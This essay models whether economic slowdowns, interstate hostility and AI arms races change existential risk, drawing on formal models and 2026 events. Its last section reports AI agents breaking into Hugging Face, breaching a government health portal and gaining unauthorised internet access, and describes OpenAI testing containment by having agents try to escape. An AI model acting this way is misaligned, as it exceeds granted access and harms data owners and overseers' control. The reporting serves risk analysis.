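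More recent models quantify Yudkowsky's idea. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), safety knowledge builds up at a steady rate over time if developers devote a fixed share of their effort to it. In the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if nobody slows AI development, with state and step risks contributing equally. One year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36. If that year came before AI became dangerous, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 39%.

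These are model settings, not measurements, and the extra year comes from restraining AI while safety research continues. A recession might slow both. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also shows how easily such results change. In its main model, as computing power grows, a given share of it becomes more valuable for serving customers but no more productive for safety research. If the part of safety research that uses computing power instead grows with the square root of the amount available, the effects of this growth cancel out.

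Competition can also determine whether growth raises or lowers existential risk. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more likely to end in disaster, or less, depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

### How much growth is worth how much risk

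In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when the growth that AI brings would justify its dangers. In his simplest model, a planner decides how intensively to use AI, which one can think of as a number of years of use (Markus Academy, 2023). More use raises consumption but also the probability of extinction. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the value of consumption for the survivors.

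Suppose AI raises income by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner continues until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. If that multiple starts at six and γ is 1, it reaches ten after 40 years. By then, the chance that AI has killed everyone is about one in three, and if people have survived, they are about 55 times as rich. The Digital Speaker's *AI* reports much the same figures from Jones. If γ is 2, the multiple rises much faster and the planner stops after four and a half years, when income is 57% higher and the risk has reached about 4%.

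Jones's planner is willing to accept a one-in-three risk of extinction in exchange for prosperity, but that doesn't make the growth safe. Someone applying the strict test considers only whether extinction becomes more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that the total danger in Jones's model depends on how far people develop AI, not how fast. The model may help governments decide when to stop developing AI, but it gives no reason to think an ordinary boom or recession would change the risk.

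### Broad and targeted ways to help

Even if growth doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe, it might still matter for the long-run future by making every later generation better off. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), considers what would happen if all progress came a year earlier. If humanity ends on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final, presumably higher one. If progress itself causes the end, for example through a weapon that kills everyone soon after its invention, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity has the same history minus one good year.

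Ord shows in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that, even in the favourable case, the gain doesn't grow with the length of the future. Suppose the quality of life is 1 today and 100 for nearly all of the next billion years. Bringing progress forward by a year is worth 99, while raising the chance of survival by one in a million is worth about 100,000. Ord allows an exception if value keeps rising exponentially until the end, but thinks this unlikely over the very long run. For most purposes, then, growth matters much to the long-run future only if it changes the risk of catastrophe.

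The philosopher Nick Beckstead, whose 2013 thesis argued that shaping the far future is important, has compared broad and targeted ways of doing so. Faster growth and better education are broad approaches because they could help people deal with many problems, while a programme against engineered pandemics is targeted. Broad approaches look best when nobody can foresee which problems will matter. Someone in 1800 who wanted to prevent nuclear war could hardly have done better than to support education and good government. But once people know about a danger and few are working on it, a targeted project has an obvious advantage.

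Growth is also less reliably helpful than many other broad goods, since it funds both dangerous and protective technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Ord likewise sees more promise in advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. He adds that if advancing everything were harmful but advancing some parts were helpful, advancing only the remaining parts would be even more harmful than advancing everything.

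### How large a growth shock would have to be

Slower growth can raise or lower humanity's chance of survival, depending on what causes the slowdown and whether it gives people more time for safety work or just more time in danger. An assessor can put rough limits on the size of the effect more easily than determine its direction.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a permanent 1% loss of technology, and so of possible consumption, sets humanity back by six months and lowers the chance of survival by about 0.03 percentage points. The slowdown could also matter because it delays AI. If spending on AI doubles every year, a 1% cut delays AI by only about five days. With the figures from *Agreements Have a Clock*, that delay would raise the chance of survival by about half a percentage point if safety research continued as before. This second effect is larger and has the opposite sign,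 but it requires a much more pessimistic view of AI.

A bank failure that permanently lowered world output by 0.002% would have one five-hundredth of these effects. It would either lower the chance of survival by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point or raise it by about a thousandth of a percentage point. Even that increase assumes that the failure cut AI spending in proportion to output and did not affect safety research.

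An event would have to be an enormous shock to pass the strict test, even if it has to remove only half of the expected loss. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a beneficial event would have to raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 82%. That would require moving growth ahead by roughly two centuries at once, making the world about fifty times as productive. A harmful event would have to halve the chance of survival, which would require stopping growth for almost 700 years at a risk of 0.1% a year. A century without growth would lower the chance of survival by about six percentage points.

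A delay to AI could pass the test with a smaller shock. About one extra year of safety research would be enough on the pessimistic figures. But if AI spending doubles every year, an economic slump would have to halve it permanently to delay AI by a year. If AI spending fell in line with the rest of the economy, the whole economy would have to halve too. That would be a far deeper collapse than the Great Depression, and it would probably reduce safety research as well. An agreement to pause AI development could provide the same extra year without making anyone in the wider economy poorer.

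## Chains that run through hostility and war between states

The next step in the argument for the truck paper is that slower growth makes countries more hostile to each other. Political scientists have studied this link for decades, and several of their studies suggest that faster growth is the greater danger. Nobody has ever observed the link from hostility to existential catastrophe, so every estimate of it is partly a guess.

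### Do bad times lead to war?

A weak economy could plausibly make war more likely. Leaders may want to seize markets or resources, hope that a war will stimulate production, try to distract voters, or take more risks when things are going badly. Halstead (2023) reviews these ideas in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a book-length study of whether warming threatens the long-run future, and finds the evidence mixed.

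Boehmer (2010), in *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict*, tested whether economic growth affects conflict between states, using a worldwide sample from 1875 to 1999. Growth raised the risk of violent conflict with another state, while slowdowns did not. He argues that several years of growth make leaders more determined, so they respond to a rival's threats and escalate instead of backing down. Growth in military spending didn't raise the risk, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects states arming for war.

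In *Economic Growth’s Catalyzing Effect on War*, Boehmer and Sacko (2023) also found that growth makes war more likely, both for individual states and for pairs of states. They think a long expansion makes leaders and the public too optimistic about using force. Trade and democracy reduced the risk of war.

Older studies of economic cycles, which Halstead summarises, give less support to either side. Joshua Goldstein looked at long cycles between 1495 and 1975 and found that wars were about equally common in upswings and downswings. The most severe wars came in upswings, perhaps because states could better afford them. William Thompson compared when wars began between 1792 and 1973 with the business cycles of Britain, the United States, France and Germany, and found no association.

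If Boehmer is right, the slowdown the applicant fears would make war slightly less likely, not more. The Great Depression is a counterexample, since it helped bring the Nazis to power. One case can't overturn a century of data, but a slump deep enough to bring down governments may affect the risk of war differently from an ordinary slowdown. There have been too few such slumps to measure their average effect.

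A country's level of wealth also matters, separately from its growth rate. Boehmer and Sobek (2005), in *Violent Adolescence*, found that states at a middling level of development are the most prone to conflict, because they have the means and the desire to pursue territorial claims. Richer states rely more on services and international commerce, and less on natural resources. Growth could therefore make a poor country more dangerous at first and safer later.

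All these results concern the growth of particular states, not of the whole world as in the truck argument. Many theorists think war is most likely when a rising, dissatisfied state begins to catch up with the leading one. If every economy slowed equally, no state would gain on another. A slowdown in the rising state alone might postpone the dangerous period, or might lead it to go to war before its chance passed.

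### Trade and trouble at home

A recession could also affect relations between states by reducing trade. Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal (2003), in *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace*, studied military disputes that caused deaths between 1885 and 1992, and found that economically important trade had a substantial pacifying effect of its own. But Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, used data on military conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that trade between two countries made conflict between them less likely, while openness to trade with the rest of the world made it more likely. A country that can buy from many others has less to lose by fighting one of its suppliers. The effects were large for countries close to each other.

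The second half of that finding is in dispute. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?*, other researchers have found that openness to the world makes conflict less likely, perhaps because countries prefer to do business with peaceful partners. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer argue in *Investing in the Peace* that the debate is too narrow, because global capital markets are much larger than trade in goods. A forecaster would therefore need to know whether a recession had reduced trade between two rivals, their trade with everyone else, or foreign investment, and even then might not know whether it had made conflict more or less likely.

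Another possible route is diversionary war, in which leaders start a conflict to distract people from trouble at home. Halstead relies here on a review by the political scientist Greg Cashman, who calls it a distinct path to war "but one that is very little traveled".

Internal trouble does seem to make conflict between states more likely in other ways. Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz found that a civil war in one of two countries raised the probability of a militarised dispute between them by 50% to 80%. They attribute this to outside intervention and fighting that spills over borders. Refugees can also raise the risk. In a model by Salehyan, two neighbours that aren't democracies and have no civil war face about a 1.2% risk of a dispute, and an extra 100,000 refugees crossing the border adds about one percentage point.

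These figures are for disputes in which a state threatens, displays or uses force, and few such disputes become wars. But they suggest which shocks deserve attention. Of nine violent revolutions between 1789 and 1979, six led to war within five years and the other three to lesser military disputes. This evidence would apply to unemployed truckers only if they caused an upheaval of that kind.

### From war to existential catastrophe

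According to Halstead, Ord puts the total existential risk this century at around 17% and guesses that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of it, or about 1.7 percentage points.

He reasons that states in conflict develop weapons they would otherwise leave alone. The Second World War led to the atomic bomb, and the Cold War led to the hydrogen bomb and a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed more than 9,000 people. Ord attributes 0.1 percentage points of existential risk to nuclear war, compared with 10 to AI and 3 to engineered pandemics. Nearly all of the 1.7 points must therefore come from technologies that states have hardly used in war yet.

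By Ord's estimate, any chain through hostility can reduce the expected loss only slightly. Even an event that abolished great-power war for the rest of the century would remove only a tenth of that loss, and the lenient version of the strict test requires half.

Stephen Clare, who has written a series of studies of great-power war, reaches figures similar to Ord's. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a later forum post that disputes his conclusions, quotes three of his estimates for this century: a 45% chance of direct conflict between great powers, a 10% chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War, and a 1% chance of a war that causes extinction. Separately, he estimates a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war, almost entirely because states would develop and use new weapons. His figures only weakly confirm Ord's, since both depend on the same judgement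 about what those weapons could do.

Even the chance of war is hard to estimate from history. The great powers have not fought a major war since 1945, and researchers disagree about whether the danger has fallen or the world has been lucky. Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, notes that one model with constant risk gives only a 21% chance of a peace this long, the same figure that a 2% chance of war each year gives for the 77 years from 1945 to 2022. He finds the long peace surprising enough to count as evidence of a change, and adds that nuclear weapons have made war more destructive and globalisation has made peace more profitable. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset is more cautious. He studied the sizes and dates of wars since 1823 and concluded that the peace would have to last at least another century to be a statistically significant trend.

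Suppose that the yearly chance of a great-power war either stayed at 2% after 1945 or fell to 0.5%. Seventy-seven years without such a war favour the lower figure by about three to one, so which figure someone finds more likely still depends a lot on what they believed before looking at the record.

| Initial belief that the risk had fallen | Belief after 77 years of peace | Chance of a great-power war between 2022 and 2100 |
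|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 58% |
| 50% | 76% | 43% |
| 80% | 93% | 36% |

This isn't how Clare reached his 45%, but it shows that reasonable people could defend quite different figures with the same evidence.

His figure for extinction requires a much longer extrapolation. He assumed that wars will keep breaking out at the historical rate of about one every two years, and that their death tolls follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war rarer by the same factor. The Second World War killed roughly 70 million people, so a war that killed all eight billion alive today would be about 114 times as deadly. If the chance of a war falls with the square root of its size, a 10% chance of another war that bad implies a 0.9% chance of extinction. If it falls in direct proportion to size, the chance is only 0.09%. No war has come close to killing everyone, so we can't tell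 from the record whether either pattern holds when the only survivors are the people hardest to reach.

*Can a war cause human extinction?* measures the share of the world's population that wars kill each year, instead of the deaths in each war. A commenter objected that this measure is very rare in the study of international relations, and pointed out that about a third of the data comes from before 1900, when no war could have been fought across three or four continents. Whichever measure is better, we can learn little from the death tolls of past wars about weapons that nobody has used. Someone who thinks engineered diseases are the main danger should base the estimate on what those diseases could do.

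### From climate change to war

Halstead has published one of the most detailed estimates of a chain through war. In this chain, warming damages agriculture, which causes civil conflict in poor countries. That conflict makes war between states more likely, which makes an existential catastrophe more likely. His best guess is that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in this way with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, and his pessimistic figure is 1 in 1,000.

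According to Halstead, the first links are fairly weak. He expects about 2.7°C of warming under current policy, with a 5% chance of 4°C. In a survey of experts, most attributed around a tenth of the risk of civil conflict so far to climate. A well-known analysis by Burke and colleagues implies a much stronger effect in future, but Halstead thinks it overstates this effect by a factor of more than two, partly because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

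He thinks climate change would do almost nothing to make war more likely between the United States and China, whose most dangerous dispute is over Taiwan, or between the United States and Russia. In his model, all of the added risk of great-power war therefore comes from wars between India and Pakistan and between India and China. About 40% of workers in both India and Pakistan are in agriculture. The studies he trusts estimate that 4°C of warming would leave India's income per person in 2100 between 8% and 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. The most pessimistic study puts the loss at 80%, which would still leave Indians more than three times as rich as today.

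In the pessimistic version, Halstead assumes that climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and that civil conflict accounts for a fifth of the risk of war between them. Climate change then accounts for a fifteenth of the risk of that war. Halstead also assumes what share a war between India and Pakistan contributes to the dangers that great-power war makes worse. One can combine these shares with Ord's figures, attributing a tenth of each danger to great-power war.

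| Danger | Ord's estimate, in percentage points | A tenth, due to great-power war | Share from India and Pakistan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.06 |

The results add up to 0.25 percentage points. Climate change accounts for a fifteenth of this, about 0.017 points, or 1 in 6,000. Halstead's pessimistic figure is six times as high because it rests on other assumptions as well, but the reconstruction shows why he finds it hard to get a large number, since the product is small even when each share is generous.

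The assumption most likely to make his best guess too low is that climate change has no effect on the risk of a war between the United States and China. Suppose such a war accounts for 90% of the AI risk that comes from great-power war, or 0.9 percentage points. If climate change were responsible for 1% of the risk of that war, it would add 9 in 100,000, nine times his best guess for the whole chain. Even if the effect seems small, it is hard to be confident that it is below 1%.

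Other critics think Halstead underestimates how disasters combine. Luke Kemp, of the University of Cambridge, argues that financial crises, conflict and outbreaks of disease caused by warming could set off other calamities and make it harder to recover from a nuclear war. Halstead has replied that one could make similar claims about badly priced water, housing regulation or poor monetary policy. If each of these added between 0.01 and 1 percentage points of existential risk, the total would be so high that civilisation could hardly have survived this long. This is a good answer to anyone who assigns a large risk to cascading disasters without tracing the steps. It is less convincing against Kemp's request for more research, because climate change, unlike housing regulation, puts pressure on every country at once.

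A reader of *Climate change and longtermism*, the forum summary of Halstead's work, pointed out that Halstead's figure of about a trillion tonnes of carbon in permafrost covers only the top three metres of soil. The reader put the total nearer 1.5 trillion. More carbon could mean more warming. But if this doubled the effect of climate change on civil conflict and the other links stayed the same, Halstead's best guess would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000.

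He may also be too pessimistic. He thinks climate change clearly makes war between states more likely overall, but if Boehmer is right about growth, the economic damage might make some wars less likely. Competition for water may not lead to war. The only recorded war fought outright over water took place 4,500 years ago between two Mesopotamian cities, and states that share rivers have cooperated far more often than they have fought.

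Halstead concludes that working directly on relations between the major powers is a better way to prevent great-power war than working on climate change. That seems right even on his pessimistic figure, which is about a seventeenth of the risk Ord attributes to great-power war.

### Treaties, summits and particular wars

Direct work on relations between states also usually has a small effect, because many other things contribute to the general level of goodwill between nations. States signed more than 3,600 treaties about water between 805 and 1984, so one more could hardly have changed that level. Cooperation in one area can also continue while relations fail in another, as it did when the commission that manages the Indus for India and Pakistan survived two wars between them.

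Treaties may matter more in large numbers. Halstead cites a study of the years 1956 to 2006, which found that pairs of states with more friendly dealings over water in the previous ten years were more likely to move towards peaceful relations, especially if they weren't already in acute conflict. This may be partly because states that are already becoming friendlier sign more agreements. Likewise, a quarrel or a failed summit can be a sign of deeper trouble, such as a disputed border, that would have existed anyway.

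A small contribution can still be worth making. On the figures above, great-power war has a 45% chance of happening and adds 1.7 percentage points of existential risk, so roughly 4% of such wars would lead to an existential catastrophe. A summit that lowered the chance of war from 45% to 44.9% would therefore lower existential risk by about 4 in 100,000. If the catastrophe were extinction, that would save about 300,000 of the people alive today in expectation. The summit would fail the strict test by a wide margin, but a funder using the graded test might still consider it well worth funding. It would be hard to show, however, that the summit would lower the chance of war by even a tenth of a percentage point.

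An event can have a much larger effect if it changes whether two particular states can fight, or what would happen if they did. India became a nuclear power in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. Halstead thinks this made war between them less likely but far more dangerous, whether or not it changed how friendly they were.

How dangerous a mistake is can depend on when it happens. On 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the pilot of an American spy plane made a navigation error near the North Pole, where the northern lights had hidden the stars. *Great power conflict*, by 80,000 Hours, includes this among the reasons to think the world came perilously close to catastrophe. At a less tense time, the same mistake would probably have led to a diplomatic protest.

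Preventing a typical great-power war that was otherwise certain would reduce existential risk by only about four percentage points. To pass the strict test, an event would normally have to change how deadly such wars are. Suppose a state built a weapon that would kill everyone in any great-power war. If the chance of war stayed at 45%, humanity's chance of surviving the century would fall from about 83% to 47%. Even the lenient threshold requires the chance of survival to halve, so this would fall just short. If the weapon also alarmed rivals so much that the chance of war rose to 60%, the chance of survival would fall to about 34%, and building the weapon would count as pivotal. But governments might instead become so much more careful that the chance of war fell to 20%. The chance of survival would then be about 68%, and building the weapon would clearly fail the test, even though it would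 be a terrible thing to do.

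## Chains that run through arms races

The argument for the truck paper ends with an AI arms race, which hostile countries would find harder to prevent. In several models of how such a race could end in catastrophe, greater hostility makes disaster more likely, but a narrower gap between rivals, or better knowledge of each other's progress, can raise or lower the risk. Someone who claims that an event "worsens the race" therefore has to explain which of these it changes.

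### Why racers cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working properly and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

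Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams are racing, with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.8 and a loss is worth nothing, so the team gains about 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because disaster becomes one percentage point more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The team therefore benefits from lowering its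 safety, and the other team has the same reason to do so.

Both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where they would lose as much as they gained by cutting further. The winner then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Both teams would have done better with complete safety, because each would still have won half the time and neither would have caused a disaster.

If e is 0.5, the difference between winning and losing is half as large. Even at complete safety, a team gains no more from a small cut than it loses, so neither team starts cutting and the risk is zero. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1.

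| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams react to it. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If every team's capability is public, the leading team only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, shrinking the lead from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers the safety level from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 90%.

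The results also depend on µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If skill matters a great deal, a team gains little by cutting safety, and extra teams can even lower the risk. Suppose e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when µ is 1, but lowers it from about 2% to 0.5% when µ is 6. The risk falls in the second case because only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

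Halving the enmity between two teams removes all the risk if nobody knows anyone's capability, which would pass the strict test. If all capabilities are public, it removes only about three-eighths of the risk, which falls short of even the lenient threshold. Smaller improvements in relations do much less. Lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.99 when nobody knows anyone's capability reduces the risk by about half a percentage point, even though a project that made two whole countries 1% less hostile would be an extraordinary success. These figures aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity on such a scale and real teams can negotiate, spy on one another and change their minds.

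### When a narrower gap or more information helps

A narrow lead is always more dangerous than a wide one in the model with public capabilities, but not always when the racers can wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that gradually come to understand a dangerous technology. At any time, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the strongest version it can build. The strongest version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

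A simplified example shows when the state that is behind will gamble. Suppose it has a 90% chance of losing if it waits. If it rushes, it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and some chance of winning, and otherwise it loses.

| Enmity | Chance that rushing wins | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of rushing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.81 | 0.56 | Rush |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.27 | 0.32 | Wait |
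| 0.9 | 5% | 0.81 | 0.88 | Wait |

A laggard is dangerous if it dreads losing and has a real chance of winning. If such a laggard catches up, the risk falls, because it can then get the same performance from technology it understands better. But if enmity is moderate, or the laggard is hopelessly far behind, catching up raises the risk, because a state that had been holding back starts to compete. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would sacrifice safety to match a new American weapon, but think Russia might.

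They also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their simulations, with enmity at 0.3, both states avoid using their strongest technology if each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, they always use it. Researchers who lowered the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would then reduce the risk, because the states would already be using the technology. By contrast, more enmity in this model either has no effect or makes disaster more likely.

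Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, a race in which everyone's capability is public is safer than one in which each state knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive.

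This partly agrees with the earlier model, where public information is also the safer of these two conditions when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1. A state that doesn't know its rival's strength may also overestimate it and, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, may then put too much into capability and too little into safety. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one, although Germany never came close. An intelligence report could make a race safer by correcting such a mistake, or more dangerous by revealing that a rival is just behind.

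The size of the gap also affects whether rivals can reach an agreement. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. Presumably a laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share.

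Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but participants who chose it accumulated a personal risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. The paper concludes that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk alone didn't explain them. But the participants risked only their own rewards, so the experiment is weak evidence of what governments would do if everyone's lives were at stake.

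### Likelier, faster or harder to stop

People who say that an event "fuels an arms race" may mean that it makes a race more likely, faster or harder to stop. These claims need different evidence, but an argument can easily start with one and end with another.

To show that an event makes a race more likely, one has to find a participant who would otherwise have stayed out. The best evidence of what participants would have done is their plans and budgets from before the event. If a race already had a 95% chance of happening, no event could add more than five percentage points. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) described a race between leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, and expected it to intensify. An event in 2026 could hardly have started that race, but it might still have brought in other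 countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of the programmes run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

To judge whether an event made a race faster, an assessor needs to know how fast AI was already advancing. Spending, chip supplies and release dates can help establish this. But a faster race isn't necessarily more dangerous. A subsidy that accelerated only the leader, for instance, might persuade a capable laggard to give up. The assessor therefore also needs to know whether developers sacrificed any safety for speed, for example by shortening their tests.

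A race becomes harder to stop if more parties have to agree to end it, if they can't check whether others are complying, or if they come to distrust each other more. We can learn little about any of this from evidence about speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing would promote secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy can make an agreement impossible to verify even if nobody works any faster. A race can also continue after the original reason for it disappears, as work on the atomic bomb did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb that July.

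The truck argument confuses these claims. Hostility between countries might once have made an AI race more likely, but the two most important competitors are already racing. The argument now depends on the claim that hostility makes the race harder to stop. To support it, the applicant would have to show that a slightly smaller world economy would reduce the chance of an agreement between the United States and China, which is only remotely connected to truckers' jobs.

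Talk of a race might also help to cause one, but only if a government would hold back when it expected its rival to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk would make no difference, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), responding in *Against racing to AGI* to people who see the situation this way, argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

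Suppose a government values both sides holding back at 10, racing alone at 6, both sides racing at 3, and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 43% chance that its rival will too. If speeches about winning lower its estimate of that chance from 50% to 40%, it will start racing, even if the rival had intended to hold back. Critch has a similar worry about companies that plan to sabotage their rivals.

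It is hard to show that talk has this effect. Leaders talk about a race most when the technology is advancing quickly, and fast progress would encourage their rivals whatever anyone said. According to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites CBS News, President Trump said in November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred abbreviation for superintelligence. Chinese leaders had probably reached the same view long before, so the remark is unlikely to have changed their plans. Good evidence would be records showing that officials had been about to restrain a programme but expanded it because of a rival's statements.

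### The events of July to December 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 show how difficult these ideas can be to apply. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The following months brought a pause in training, calls for a slowdown, a White House accord and talks between the United States and China. A later account could easily present the intrusion as the turning point that led to all the rest.

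Other warnings would probably have taken the July intrusion's place. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Without the intrusion, the public might have learned of the problem a few months later. The intrusion's main effects were an earlier start to OpenAI's review of its agents' behaviour and greater publicity.

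The intrusion could have reduced the incentive to race by persuading governments and companies that their most powerful systems were more dangerous than they had thought. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, states sometimes hold back when each attempt to use their strongest technology becomes riskier. But a company can also fix the weaknesses and carry on. Like Yudkowsky's imagined malfunction of robotic cars, the intrusion would pass the strict test only if it led to lasting restraint that nothing else would have produced.

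In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. These repairs were useful, though OpenAI might have made some of them without pausing. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, but they hadn't verified that the company had fixed them, according to The Straits Times.

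The pessimistic figures for an extra year of safety research in *Agreements Have a Clock* give an upper limit on the value of the lost time. On those figures, an 11-day pause would raise the chance of survival by about one percentage point if every developer stopped and safety research continued. But only OpenAI paused, and its staff spent the time on containing models, which may not help much with giving them the right goals. The delay's effect was therefore probably far below one point. It gave other companies no reason to slow down, and may have given some of them a chance to catch up.

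The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a global slowdown in advanced AI development, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Trump rejected it, saying that the United States couldn't let China take the lead. If each of these companies would hold back provided the others did, such statements could weaken the incentive to race by making each more confident that the others would hold back too. But a company could endorse a slowdown while continuing at full speed, so the statements by themselves required no sacrifice. They would deserve more credit if they had led to a shared limit on training that the companies wouldn't otherwise have accepted.

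Instead, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House in late September covering internal controls, audits and board supervision, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the latest details, from a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. None of these commitments limits how fast the companies develop AI.

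Common standards could still make a race safer. In the example with two teams at maximum enmity, both cut their safety to 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If a rule prevented either team from going below 0.6, the risk would fall to 40%. A minimum of 0.75 would halve the original risk to 25%, enough to meet the lenient threshold. Neither team would lose ground to the other, because the rule would apply to both.

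The accord is much weaker than such a rule. The companies joined voluntarily, developers in China haven't signed, and a company that broke its promises might still gain an advantage. Some outside checking would have happened anyway, since METR and Redwood Research had piloted a review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. For now, the accord's effect is the extra checking at companies that would otherwise have done less. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. That would reduce the temptation to cheat but still leave out foreign rivals.

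Relations between the United States and China matter more, because an agreement between them could cover the main competitors in both countries. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that Beijing's refers to "AI" throughout. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed the incident channel a few days earlier and kept chip export controls out of the talks.

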